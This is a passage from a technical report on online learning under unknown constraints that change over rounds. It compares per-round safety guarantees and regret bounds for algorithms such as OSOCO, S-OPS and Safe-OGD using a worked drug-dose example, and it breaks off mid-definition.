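# Safety in every round when an unknown constraint drifts or is chosen by an adversary

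## The setting: unknown constraints, safety in every round, and regret

Online learning is the part of machine learning in which a learner makes decisions one after another and finds out how good each one was only after making it. Its standard form, online convex optimization, goes back to a 2003 paper by Martin Zinkevich. In each round, the learner picks a point from a known convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). A convex, bowl-shaped loss function then appears, and the learner incurs a loss equal to the function's value at that point. The theory assumes almost nothing about where the losses come from, but it does assume that the learner knows from the start which points it may choose.

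In many problems, the learner lacks that knowledge. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives the example of a robot whose safety depends on a payload of unknown weight. Such a learner has to discover its limits without ever exceeding them. Most methods that achieve this rely on a fixed limit, because a measurement from round 10 is then still valid in round 1,000. If the limit changes, old measurements become less reliable, and an action that was safe in one round may be unsafe in the next.

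### The protocol and a running example

The interaction lasts T rounds. In round t, the learner picks an action x_t from a bounded convex set, suffers a loss f_t(x_t), and is subject to a constraint g_t(x_t) ≤ 0. A positive value of g_t(x_t) is the amount by which the action violates the constraint, and a negative value is slack. In *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025), the learner sees the functions f_t and g_t only after choosing x_t. *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (Neely and Yu, 2017) uses the same order and allows several constraints, which can be combined into a single g_t by taking their maximum.

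In the running example, the action is a dose x between 0 and 1. In round t the patient tolerates doses up to a limit b_t, which the learner does not know, so the constraint is x ≤ b_t, or g_t(x) = x − b_t ≤ 0. The loss is f_t(x) = 1 − x, so a higher dose is better as long as the patient tolerates it. The best dose in each round is therefore b_t, the largest safe dose, and a learner can achieve a low loss only by choosing doses close to this limit, where a small error breaks the constraint. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses nearly the same one-dimensional problem, with the constraint x − 1/2 ≤ 0 and the loss −x, to derive limits on what algorithms can achieve.

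### Safety in every round and violation added up over rounds

Suppose the limit stays at 0.5 for four rounds and the learner gives doses of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The constraint values are +0.4, −0.4, +0.4 and −0.4. They sum to zero, so the constraint holds on average, even though two of the four doses exceed the limit by 80 per cent. The losses sum to 2.0, the same as for four doses of 0.5, so neither total distinguishes this learner from one that gives 0.5 in every round and never exceeds the limit.

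Per-round safety rules the pattern out because it requires g_t(x_t) ≤ 0 in every round. Much of the literature only bounds some form of cumulative violation, and the forms differ in whether slack in one round can offset a breach in another. Neely and Yu require the time average of the constraint values to be at most slightly positive, so slack fully offsets breaches. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, objected that strictly feasible rounds can then cancel violations, and they summed the squares of the positive parts instead. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, also chose a measure in which slack cannot offset a breach. Aggarwal adds an intermediate measure, the largest total overspend in any stretch of consecutive rounds, which equals the size of the reserve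 (a battery, for instance) needed to cover every overspend. For the alternating doses, the measures have the following values (calculated here).

| Measure | Can slack offset a breach? | Four rounds | T rounds (T even) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all constraint values, if positive | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Largest sum over consecutive rounds | Only within the stretch | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum of positive parts | No | 0.8 | 0.2T |
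| Sum of squared positive parts | No | 0.32 | 0.08T |
| Number of rounds with a breach | No | 2 | T/2 |

The measures in the upper rows may suit a monthly energy budget, but they don't suit a drug, and even the stricter sums can allow harm. A typical theorem bounds the sum of positive parts by a multiple of √T. With T = 10,000 and a multiple of one, the bound is 100, which allows 250 doses that each exceed the limit by 0.4. Hamoud and colleagues make this criticism of most earlier work with changing constraints, where the average violation per round tends to zero but individual rounds may still be unsafe.

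Papers use the word "hard" in different senses. Aggarwal's "hard violation" is the sum of positive parts, and this sum may be large. In *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (2025), "hard constraints" are ones that the algorithm must satisfy in every round.

When measurements are noisy, a learner often cannot be certain of staying safe, so the guarantee is instead that, with probability at least 1 − p, no round of the whole run breaks the constraint. This is stronger than limiting the failure probability in each round separately, since a probability of 0.05 per round would allow an average of 50 breaches in 1,000 rounds. A still weaker guarantee requires the constraint to hold only in expectation. For example, a learner that flips a coin between the doses 0.9 and 0.1 under a limit of 0.5 satisfies the constraint in expectation in every round but breaks it in about half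 of them. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) gives separate guarantees of no violation with high probability and no violation in expectation.

### Regret against a fixed and a moving benchmark

Safety alone is easy in the dose example: always give 0. The patient then gets no treatment and the loss is 1 in every round. The second yardstick, regret, measures what the learner gives up, and it comes in two kinds:

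- static regret = f_1(x_1) + … + f_T(x_T), minus the total loss of the best single action that meets the stated constraints;
- dynamic regret = the same sum, minus the total loss of the best feasible action chosen afresh in each round.

Both benchmarks are chosen in hindsight. The usual aim is sublinear regret, meaning that regret divided by T tends to zero, so in the long run the learner does about as well per round as the benchmark. A regret of √T averages 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

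A learner can have small static regret and still perform poorly when conditions change. Suppose the limits now alternate between 0.8 and 0.4. The best fixed dose that is safe in every round is 0.4, which loses 0.6 per round, or 2.4 over four rounds. The best changing doses are 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, with a total loss of 1.6. Over these four rounds, a learner that always gives 0.4 has static regret zero and dynamic regret 0.8, and its dynamic regret grows by 0.2 per round on average for as long as the limits alternate. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example in which the two benchmarks differ by T/4 even without an unknown constraint, because the loss function changes once, halfway through.

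Static regret also depends on what the fixed action has to satisfy. Neely and Yu compare the learner with actions that are feasible in all rounds. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, use that benchmark when an adversary picks the constraints. When the constraints are independent random draws, they require the fixed action to be feasible only in expectation. If a fair coin sets each limit to 0.8 or 0.4, the first benchmark is the dose 0.4 and the second is 0.6, which is too high half the time. A learner that has to be safe in every round and does not know how the coin will fall cannot match the performance of 0.6. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) showed in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that a third benchmark, an action feasible on average over the actual sequence, is in general too strong even for learners that may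 break the constraint in single rounds.

There may also be no fixed action to compare with. If a drug works only within 0.1 of a target level, and the target moves from 0.2 to 0.8, no single dose works both before and after the move. Hamoud and colleagues therefore use dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best feasible action in each round. This is the more demanding standard, since a bound on dynamic regret also holds against every other feasible sequence of actions.

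### Why the learner needs a safe action before it starts

The learner has no measurements before the first round. If it knows only that the limit lies somewhere between 0 and 1, any positive dose might exceed the limit, and only a dose of 0 is certain to be safe. Other problems have no obviously safe action, so the first action may violate the constraint. Sridharan and Yoo state that learning without violations is impossible unless the learner is given an initial set of safe actions, and they require those actions to remain safe in every later situation. Hamoud and colleagues need only one point that is safe in the first round, because in their setting the constraint cannot move far from one round to the next.

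Slack at the known safe action often matters. Hutchinson and colleagues study constraints of the form Ax ≤ b, where the learner knows b but not the matrix A, and where the zero action is safe with room to spare. Measuring at zero gives only noise, because A times zero is zero for every A. But the learner also knows a bound S on the length of each row of A, so any action no longer than the smallest entry of b divided by S is also safe (worked out here). The learner can take measurements within that small ball and use them to build a confidence set, a range of constraints that contains the true one with high probability.

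Assuming that some action has slack is different from assuming that the learner knows a safe action. The Slater gap is a depth G such that in every round some action satisfies g_t ≤ −G. If the dose limit never falls below 0.2, the dose 0 always has slack of at least 0.2, so G = 0.2. The learner may not know which action has the slack, and that action can change between rounds. In the target example, every round has a gap of 0.1, at a dose that moves with the target. Neely and Yu make the stronger assumption that one fixed action keeps its slack in all rounds. The guarantees tend to depend on the size of the gap. Yu and colleagues point out that an earlier bound on cumulative violation for random constraints is proportional to √T divided by the gap, so it becomes useless as the gap approaches zero.

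### Who moves the constraint, and when and how the learner sees it

Problems that share this protocol can differ enormously in difficulty, and three questions account for most of the difference.

The constraint may be unknown but constant, as when the patient's tolerance never changes. It may vary by chance, with each limit drawn independently from the same distribution, or it may drift slowly. An adversary may also choose it, which in this literature means only that guarantees must hold for even the worst sequence of limits, with no statistical assumptions about the sequence. If the adversary is unrestricted, the learner can't infer anything about the next limit from past ones, and the impossibility results follow from this.

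Settings differ in when the learner sees the limit. A learner that sees it before acting can stay safe by staying below a known number, and only the losses remain uncertain. If the constraint appears only after the action, as in the work of Neely and Yu and of Hamoud and colleagues, the learner's knowledge is always at least one round old. In one mixed case, the protocol of Sridharan and Yoo, the learner first sees a context, such as the patient's weight, and the limit depends on that context through a fixed rule that the learner does not know.

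With full-information feedback, the learner receives the whole function g_t. The alternative is to receive only the constraint value at the action it played, usually with noise. In the dose example, an exact value would be as good as the whole function, because the limit is the dose minus the constraint value. But if the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.1, one reading locates the limit to within about 0.2 either way, and the average of 100 readings locates it to within about 0.02, provided the limit hasn't moved in the meantime. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) describe the same dilemma for unknown rewards as one between remembering and forgetting, because using more past data reduces the noise, but older data may no longer be accurate.

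Noise can even hide whether the constraint moves. Aggarwal compares two cases. In the first, the limit is fixed at 0.5 and each reading is off by a random plus or minus θ. In the second, the readings are exact but the limit jumps between 0.5 − θ and 0.5 + θ. The learner receives the same kind of numbers in both cases, yet a dose of 0.5 is always safe in the first and too high about half the time in the second.

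### Two ways to limit how fast the constraint moves

"Slow drift" has two definitions in use. Under a drift cap δ, which Hamoud and colleagues assume, g_t(x) differs from g_{t−1}(x) by at most δ at every action x and in every round after the first. A variation budget V, which Besbes and colleagues introduced for loss functions in their 2013 paper, bounds only the total change. It limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change at any action between consecutive rounds to at most V. V_f denotes the budget for the losses and V_g the budget for the constraints. In the dose example, the change between two rounds is the distance the limit moves.

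A cap on each step implies a budget for the total change, since T rounds with steps of at most δ add up to at most δT. A budget doesn't imply a useful cap, because the total change can all happen in one step. With 1,000 rounds and a budget of 0.2, the limit may slide from 0.6 to just above 0.4 in steps of 0.0002, which also respects a cap of 0.0002. Or it may stay at 0.6 for 500 rounds and then drop to 0.4 in one step, which is within the budget but a thousand times larger than the cap allows.

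The two paths differ greatly in how hard it is to stay safe (the figures here were calculated for this report). Suppose the learner sees each limit exactly, one round late, and always gives the last limit minus 0.0002. It never overdoses on the sliding path, but on the path with the drop it gives 0.5998 in round 501, when the limit is 0.4. To guarantee safety knowing only the budget, a learner would have to stay 0.2 below the last limit in every round until the drop, because the drop could come at any time.

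One bad round in 1,000 affects regret less than it affects safety, because regret is summed over all rounds. Besbes and colleagues proved, for changing losses without an unknown constraint, that sublinear dynamic regret is possible when the budget for total change grows more slowly than T and impossible when it grows in proportion to T. Their result does not depend on whether the losses change gradually or abruptly. Hamoud and colleagues therefore use a budget V_f for the losses but a cap δ on how much the constraint can change per round, and they remark that a large abrupt change in the constraint may make safety impossible to guarantee. The cap alone is not enough to control regret, because with a fixed δ the constraint's total movement V_g can still grow in proportion to T, so they let δ shrink as the horizon gets longer.

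## A fixed unknown constraint: how safety in every round is achieved

If the constraint never moves, both the drift cap δ and the budget V_g are zero. Old measurements stay valid, so noise is the learner's only difficulty. Hutchinson and colleagues built their algorithm, Optimistically Safe OCO (OSOCO), for this case. It satisfies the constraint in every round with high probability, and its static regret grows like √T up to logarithmic factors. An adversary may still choose the losses, and the learner sees each loss function in full after acting.

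The constraint is again Ax ≤ b with an unknown matrix A, and after playing x_t the learner receives y_t = Ax_t plus noise. The dose example has this form if a dose x causes a side effect of strength ax, where a is the patient's unknown sensitivity, and the side effect must not exceed 1. The dose limit is then 1/a, so a sensitivity of 5/3 means a limit of 0.6.

### The estimate and its confidence width

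The learner estimates A by regularised least squares, which finds the matrix that best fits all measurements so far, with a small penalty on large entries. It needs two quantities, each a sum over all past rounds s:

- V = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ, where λ is a positive constant and I the identity matrix; V is large in directions that the learner has tried often;
- Â = (Σ y_s x_sᵀ) V⁻¹, the estimate of A.

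In the dose example, V is λ plus the sum of the squared doses. The estimated sensitivity â is the sum of each dose times its side effect, divided by V.

The estimate is more accurate in some directions than in others. At an action x, its error is at most the confidence width β√(xᵀV⁻¹x), which is small if the learner has often played in the direction of x. A theorem that Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2011 supplies the multiplier β:

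β_t = σ √(d log(n(1 + (t−1)D²/λ)/p)) + S√λ.

Here σ is the noise level, d the number of dimensions, n the number of constraints, D/2 the maximum length of an action, and S the known bound on the rows of A. With probability at least 1 − p, the true value Ax lies within one width of Âx for every action in every round. The logarithm is needed to cover all rounds at once.

### The optimistic set, the pessimistic set and the scaled action

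The width gives a range of constraints that are consistent with the data, and from this range the learner derives two sets of actions:

- the pessimistic set contains the actions with Âx + width ≤ b, which satisfy every constraint in the range;
- the optimistic set contains the actions with Âx − width ≤ b, which satisfy at least one constraint in the range.

As long as the range contains the true constraint, the truly safe set lies between the pessimistic and optimistic sets. Suppose the estimated sensitivity is 5/3 and the data give a range of 4/3 to 2 for the true sensitivity. The pessimistic set then ends at a dose of 1/2 and the optimistic set at 3/4, with the true limit of 0.6 in between.

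In each round, a standard online learning algorithm picks an action x̃_t from the optimistic set as if all of it were safe. OSOCO then multiplies x̃_t by the largest factor γ_t between 0 and 1 that brings it into the pessimistic set, and plays the result. If x̃_t is the dose 3/4, the factor is 2/3 and the patient receives 1/2. Scaling keeps the direction of x̃_t, which moving to the nearest point of the pessimistic set may not do, though it would be just as safe. The learner therefore gathers data in that direction, and the pessimistic set grows there. In the example, once V is a hundred times larger, the width is a tenth of what it was. The optimistic dose is then 0.612 and the pessimistic dose 0.588 (calculated here).

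Scaling relies on the small ball of safe actions around zero, which exists only because the zero action has slack. Suppose instead that the learner knows only a feasible action on the boundary, where there is no slack, and that the readings are noisy. Aggarwal proved that any algorithm whose regret is at most of order √T on every problem must then incur a violation of order σ√(T log T) on some of them, even though the constraint is fixed and affine.

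OSOCO recomputes the two sets only when the determinant of V, a measure of the total information, has doubled, and it then restarts the inner algorithm on the new optimistic set. This divides the run into at most 4d log T phases, or about 55 for one dimension and a million rounds.

The optimistic set is usually not convex in more than one dimension, so plain gradient descent can't serve as the inner algorithm. One alternative is Hedge, which spreads probability over a fine grid of actions and shifts it towards those with low past losses. However, the grid becomes enormous in high dimensions. Hutchinson and colleagues also give a faster version that covers a slightly enlarged optimistic set with 2d convex pieces, runs gradient descent in each piece, and uses Hedge to choose among the pieces. Its regret is of order d^{3/2}√T, compared with d√T for the grid.

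### Why the regret is of order √T

The regret has two parts. The first is what the learner would lose by playing the optimistic actions x̃_t directly. The optimistic set contains every truly safe action, including the benchmark, so the inner algorithm's regret guarantee bounds this part. Restarting the algorithm in each phase adds only a logarithmic factor.

The other part is the cost of safety, meaning the extra loss from playing γ_t x̃_t instead of x̃_t. Write b_min for the smallest entry of b, which is the slack at the zero action, and w_t for the confidence width at the action played. The key inequality in the proof is

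γ_t ≥ 1 − 2w_t / b_min.

An optimistic action overshoots the pessimistic limit by at most two widths, so shrinking the action in proportion to the width is enough to make it safe. In the dose example this bound is exact, since the width at the dose 1/2 is 1/6 and 1 − 2/6 is the factor 2/3 from above. The total loss from staying safe is therefore at most proportional to the sum of the widths. After t similar doses the width is roughly a constant divided by √t, so over T rounds the widths add up to about 2√T times that constant. In several dimensions, the elliptic potential lemma gives the same rate up to logarithms, because the learner can act in a poorly known direction for only a limited number of rounds before those actions provide enough data about it.

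Earlier, Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, achieved regret of order T^{2/3} with the same kind of safety guarantee. Their learner plays small random deviations from a known safe action for the first T^{2/3} rounds, computes a pessimistic set once, and runs gradient descent inside it in the remaining rounds.

The constants in the OSOCO bound are large. With reading noise of 0.1, a sensitivity of at most 2.5, a true limit of 0.6, and p = 0.01, the bound on the regret added by safety is about 22,600 for 10,000 rounds, while a learner that never treats the patient has a total regret of only 6,000. For a million rounds, the bound is about 280,000 and that learner's regret is 600,000, so the bound starts to be informative (figures calculated for this report). Actual performance may be much better than the bound. In the simulations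 of Hutchinson and colleagues, with two-dimensional actions and 30 trials, an older algorithm that controls only cumulative violation had the lowest regret but broke the constraints considerably. OSOCO had the second-lowest regret and never broke the fixed constraint.

### Where the argument needs a fixed constraint

Nothing above required the losses to be stable. The constraint is different, and two steps fail if it moves.

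The estimate Â pools the measurements from all past rounds and weights them equally. This is right only if they are all noisy measurements of the same A. If A changes, least squares returns a blend of the old and new constraints.

V only grows, so the width at any given action keeps falling, apart from the slow logarithmic growth of β. The learner has no step that makes it less certain again. Once the data rule out a constraint, the learner treats it as impossible, even if that constraint applies in a later round.

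The confidence width accounts only for noise. For changing rewards, *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) splits the error of the same estimator into one term from parameter changes and another from noise. More data reduce the noise term but may not reduce the other. In *Randomized Exploration for Non-Stationary Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019), once the parameter varies, the confidence set contains a weighted average of past and current parameters with high probability, but not necessarily the current parameter.

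### The limit drops from 0.6 to 0.4

The dose example shows how bad this can get (all figures in this subsection are this report's own calculations). Writing its constraint as x ≤ b_t keeps the arithmetic simple, because the dose minus the reading directly measures the limit and measurements can be pooled by averaging them. The noise is assumed to be normal with standard deviation 0.1. After N measurements, the learner gives a dose equal to the average minus 0.5/√N, a margin of five standard errors. If the limit were fixed, this margin would keep every dose safe over 10,000 rounds with a probability above 99 per cent.

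The limit is 0.6 for the first 100 rounds and 0.4 from then on. With the noise averaged out, the pooled estimate after N measurements is 0.4 + 20/N. It approaches 0.4 so slowly that it is still 0.01 too high 1,900 rounds after the drop.

| Measurements since the drop | Pooled estimate | Dose given next | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.150 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.465 | 0.065 |
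| 300 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.025 |
| 900 | 0.420 | 0.404 | 0.004 |
| 1,500 | 0.4125 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 9,900 | 0.402 | 0.397 | None |

The dose is too high while 20/N exceeds 0.5/√N, that is, until N reaches 1,600. So 100 rounds of outdated data cause about 1,500 unsafe doses in a row, with a total excess of about 25. The learner eventually recovers only because the bias shrinks like 1/N, faster than the safety margin, which shrinks like 1/√N.

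The longer a patient's tolerance has been stable, the longer the learner keeps giving unsafe doses after it changes. The value of N at which the doses become safe again grows with the square of the number of old measurements. With 1,000 rounds at the old limit instead of 100, and the same margin, the learner would give about 159,000 unsafe doses.

In the version with an unknown sensitivity, old measurements at higher doses also outweigh new ones at lower doses, because least squares weights each measurement by the square of the dose. One old measurement at a dose of 0.6 counts as much as 2.25 new ones at 0.4. OSOCO's doses would come down later still, because it updates its sets only when a phase ends.

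A learner could instead intersect all its confidence intervals, permanently ruling out any limit that falls outside one of them. After 100 rounds its interval runs from 0.55 to 0.65, so it has already excluded the new limit. It would go on giving doses of 0.55 for another 78 rounds, each exceeding the limit by 0.15, until no limit was consistent with all the data and it could tell that something had changed. The obvious fix is to discard old measurements, as *Hedging the Drift* (2019) does by using only a recent window.

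### Constraints drawn independently in each round

Pooling can handle one kind of change. Suppose the constraint in round t is A_t x ≤ b_t, and each pair (A_t, b_t) is drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. Hutchinson and colleagues treat the average constraint as the fixed one and the deviation from it as noise. The learner's reading in round t is then the average constraint's value at x_t plus noise, which has mean zero whatever the learner has done so far because the new draw doesn't depend on the past. The problem has the same form as before, so OSOCO runs with its structure unchanged.

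The learner must know that the zero action has slack on average and how large that slack is. With this knowledge, the expected constraint value is at most zero in every round, and the expected regret against the best fixed action that satisfies the average constraint is again of order √T. Earlier work on independent draws allowed general convex constraints and did not need a known safe action, but it showed only that the expected cumulative violation is at most a multiple of √T.

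OSOCO tightens the constraint by b_min/T to turn a high-probability guarantee into one that holds in expectation. It also sets the failure probability low enough that the expected violation from rare failures stays within this margin. The tightening adds only a constant to the total regret.

The weakness is that a dose counts as safe if it meets the constraint on average. Suppose a fair coin sets the patient's sensitivity to 1 or 3 in each round, so the dose limit is either 1 or 1/3. The average sensitivity is 2, so the average constraint allows a dose of 0.5. At that dose, the side effect is 0.5 in half of the rounds and 1.5 in the other half, which is 50 per cent above the allowed level of 1. The theorem still holds because the average side effect is exactly 1, but the sum of positive parts grows by 0.25 per round on average (worked out here).

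More learning does not help. Early on, the range of possible average sensitivities is wide, so the pessimistic dose is below 1/3 and the patient is safe whichever way the coin falls. Once the top of the range falls below 3, the dose rises above 1/3 and exceeds the limit in about half of the rounds. The algorithm has learned the average constraint correctly, but each dose is subject to that day's limit.

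Safety in every realised round would require the learner to stay below the lowest limit that can occur. The learner can't determine that limit from an average, and noise in the readings can hide it. Aggarwal links the difficulty of keeping the sum of positive parts small to the known statistical problem of estimating the largest value of a distribution from noisy samples.

### Markov decision processes with stochastic hard constraints

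The same division, with arbitrary losses but stable constraints, appears in tasks that take several steps. A Markov decision process models such a task. At each step the system is in some state, the learner picks an action, and the next state is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability that the learner picks each action in each state.

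In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each step also incurs costs. The expected total of each cost over an episode (one complete run of the task) must stay below a threshold. In a course of treatment, the state might be the patient's condition on a given day, with that day's dose as the action and that day's side effects as the cost. An episode corresponds to a round, and a policy corresponds to the action chosen for a whole round, not to the action taken at a single step.

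*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) lets an adversary choose the losses in every episode. The costs are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and the transition probabilities are unknown but fixed. The learner sees losses and costs only for the states and actions it visits. For each state and action, it averages all the costs it has observed there and adds a confidence width that shrinks with the number of visits. This pooling relies on a fixed cost distribution, so the paper's claim that its methods can handle general non-stationary environments applies only to the losses.

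The safe algorithm, S-OPS, is given a safe policy that satisfies the constraints with some margin, along with that policy's expected costs. In each episode, S-OPS selects a promising candidate policy from an optimistic set and computes a pessimistic upper bound on its cost. It then tosses a weighted coin to decide which of the two policies to run. If the threshold is 3, the safe policy costs 2 and the upper bound for the candidate is 5, S-OPS runs the safe policy with probability 2/3. The expected cost is then at most 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 5 = 3. The coin toss plays the same role as the scaling step in OSOCO, which reduces the dose instead.

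With probability at least 1 − 5p, the expected cost stays within every threshold in all episodes, where the expectation is over the random costs, the random path through the states and the coin toss. If the candidate in the example has a true expected cost of 4, a third of the episodes run a policy whose expected cost exceeds the threshold. Stradi and colleagues motivate hard constraints with self-driving cars, since avoiding one collision doesn't undo an earlier one. However, their guarantee covers only average costs, so the actual cost of a single episode can exceed its threshold.

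The regret depends on two margins. Let m be the margin of the policy that the learner knows at the start, and let G be the Slater gap, here the largest margin that any policy achieves in expectation. Stradi and colleagues proved a regret bound for S-OPS of order √T/m² when m is below 1, and a lower bound of order √T/G. These can be far apart if the known policy is only just safe. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, closed the gap up to logarithmic factors. They first improved the analysis of S-OPS to √T/m. They then introduced MA-OPS, which uses the early episodes to find a better safe policy:

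1. It computes an optimistic estimate of G and the policy that appears to achieve it.
2. It computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's margin.
3. It mixes the policy with the known safe one, as S-OPS does, so that the expected costs stay within the thresholds during the search.
4. It stops when the known policy or the new one has a margin of at least half the optimistic estimate of G, and then runs S-OPS from that policy.

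The search takes on the order of 1/(mG) episodes, and the total regret is of order √T/G + 1/(mG). With a million episodes, G = 0.1 and m = 0.01, the regret is about 11,000, compared with 100,000 for √T/m and ten million for √T/m², leaving out constants and logarithms (calculated here). The last figure exceeds the number of episodes, so the original bound would be uninformative.

Both terms are unavoidable for a learner that keeps expected costs within the thresholds in every episode. For the first term, Zuo and Stradi compare two problems. In one, the best action costs exactly the threshold, and in the other it costs about 1/√T more. To be safe in the second problem, the learner has to give worse actions a probability of about 1/(G√T) in every episode. It can't reliably tell the two problems apart in T episodes, so it has to do the same in the first problem, where the regret adds up to √T/G.

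The second term comes from the start of the run. A learner that must be safe under two possible cost distributions can give the informative actions a total probability of only about m/G. Each such action yields information of order G², so an episode yields about mG, and the learner needs on the order of 1/(mG) episodes before it can abandon the known policy.

Stradi and colleagues also cover the case in which some policy has slack but the learner doesn't know which. Their algorithm CV-OPS first searches for such a policy and may violate the constraints during the search. The table omits logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem.

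| Algorithm | Constraint | Known at the start | Guarantee | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSOCO | Fixed and linear | An action with slack | Constraint holds in every round, with high probability | √T |
| OSOCO, independent draws | Linear, redrawn each round | An action with slack on average, and its average constraint value | Constraint holds in expectation in every round | √T |
| S-OPS | Costs redrawn each episode | A policy with margin m | Expected costs within thresholds in every episode, with high probability | √T/m |
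| MA-OPS | Costs redrawn each episode | A policy with margin m | Expected costs within thresholds in every episode, with high probability | √T/G + 1/(mG) |
| CV-OPS | Costs redrawn each episode | Only that a policy with slack exists | Total violation bounded by a constant of order 1/G⁴, with high probability | √T/min(G, G²) + 1/G⁴ |

In every row, the losses can change arbitrarily from one round to the next, while the constraint, or at least its average, stays the same. When an adversary also chooses the costs, the learner usually has to be held to a weaker standard. For example, *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses ordinary regret for stochastic constraints, but for adversarial ones it uses α-regret, which compares the learner with only a fraction of the benchmark's reward.

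## Constraints that change in ways the learner sees before acting

OSOCO fails when the constraint moves because the learner relies on old measurements and gets no warning of the change. A learner that sees the relevant change before acting can stay safe even when an adversary moves the constraint a long way in a single round.

### A feasible set revealed before each action

In the simplest case, the learner sees the whole set X_t of allowed actions before it picks x_t, and only the loss is still unknown. Zhou and Tzoumas (2023), in *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Linear Dynamical Systems*, give an algorithm for this case called Safe Online Gradient Descent (Safe-OGD). After round t, the learner does the following:

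1. It computes a provisional action x′ = x_t − η∇f_t(x_t), a step from x_t in the direction in which the latest loss falls fastest. The step size is η.
2. It sees the next set X_{t+1}.
3. It plays the point of X_{t+1} nearest to x′.

The learner chooses every action from the current set, so every action is safe. The learner needs no cap on drift and no Slater gap, and consecutive sets need not overlap. Each set only has to be convex and lie within a region of known diameter D.

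That leaves regret. Against any sequence of feasible actions, the dynamic regret of Safe-OGD is at most

ηTL²/2 + 7D²/(4η) + DC/η + DS/η,

where L is the steepest slope of any loss. C is the path length, the total distance that the benchmark's actions move over the run. S measures the effect of the changing sets. Each round contributes the distance between two points, the one nearest to x′ in the old set and the one nearest to x′ in the new set. With η proportional to 1/√T, the bound is of order √T(1 + C + S). If the set never changes, S is zero and the bound is the classic one for online gradient descent.

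The extra term comes from the projection step. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set never takes the learner further from any point in that set. But the benchmark action for round t lies in X_t, and the learner projects onto X_{t+1}, which may not contain that action.

On the earlier path where the dose limit drops from 0.6 to 0.4 after 500 rounds, Safe-OGD sees the new limit before choosing the dose and lowers the dose in time. Starting from a dose of 0 with η = 1/√1000, it loses about 6 in total while the dose climbs to 0.6 and nothing afterward. The bound is about 84 (calculated here).

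Rising limits are harder for it. If the limit alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 and η is 0.01, the dose ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.41, because it can rise by only one step before the limit falls again. Over 10,000 rounds the dynamic regret is about 1,950 (also calculated here), though no dose is unsafe. S is small in this example because the learner never gets near the higher limit, but C grows by 0.4 per round.

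Zhang, Lu and Zhou proved in 2018 that no algorithm can guarantee dynamic regret below the order of √(T(1 + C)), even on a fixed set, so some dependence on C is unavoidable. *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities* (2024) concludes from this that sublinear regret requires a limit on either the path length or how much the losses change. A learner that knew C + S in advance could choose a larger step and reduce the Safe-OGD bound to √(T(1 + C + S)) (derived in this report). But S is hard to know in advance because it depends on the learner's actions as well as on the sets. Zhou and Tzoumas leave open whether their bound is optimal, and the bound in a follow-up paper, *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Control-Affine Systems* (2023), still contains S.

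Zhou and Tzoumas designed the algorithm mainly for robots, which have to work out the safe set for themselves. A quadrotor's next state, for example, is a known function of its current state and the command, plus a disturbance, such as wind, with a known maximum size. The controller considers only commands that keep the next state within the limits for every possible disturbance, so it has to know the limits one step ahead. There may be no such command, for example if a quadrotor is flying too fast towards a wall. Zhou and Tzoumas assume that a safe command always exists. Their appendix describes a way to ensure this by planning several steps ahead, but the limits must then be known over the whole planning horizon, and those at the far end must never tighten from one round to the next.

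In their simulations of a hovering quadrotor, with 500 steps and six kinds of noise, every controller stayed within the limits. Safe-OGD had an average total loss of 142.5, compared with 93.7 and 56.0 for two robust controllers that plan ten steps ahead, but it ran 9 and 114 times faster, respectively. The regret guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the benchmark restarts from the learner's own state in every round, so regret doesn't count the later losses that result from the learner having steered itself into a bad position.

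### A fixed rule and a changing context

Often the learner can't see the limit, only something that the limit depends on. In the setting Sridharan and Yoo analyse, an adversary picks a context c_t in each round, and the learner sees it before choosing x_t. The constraint is f*(x_t, c_t) ≤ 0, where f* is unknown but belongs to a known class F. After choosing, the learner sees the loss function and a noisy reading of f*(x_t, c_t). In the notation of the protocol, g_t(x) = f*(x, c_t), so the constraint can change between rounds as much as the context makes it change, while f* stays fixed.

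Suppose the learner chooses a dose x_t for a new patient in each round, and the dose limit is an unknown multiple k of the patient's weight c_t. Weights are in units of 100 kg and range from 0.4 to 1. The true value of k is 0.6, so the limits range from 0.24 to 0.6, but the learner knows only that k is between 0.2 and 1. The learner gets a noisy reading of the constraint value x_t − kc_t, so the dose minus the reading is a noisy measurement of the limit.

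The algorithm begins with a regression oracle, which is any method that predicts the constraint value at the action played. Write ẑ_t for the prediction. The oracle must guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − p,

Σ (ẑ_t − f*(x_t, c_t))² ≤ R

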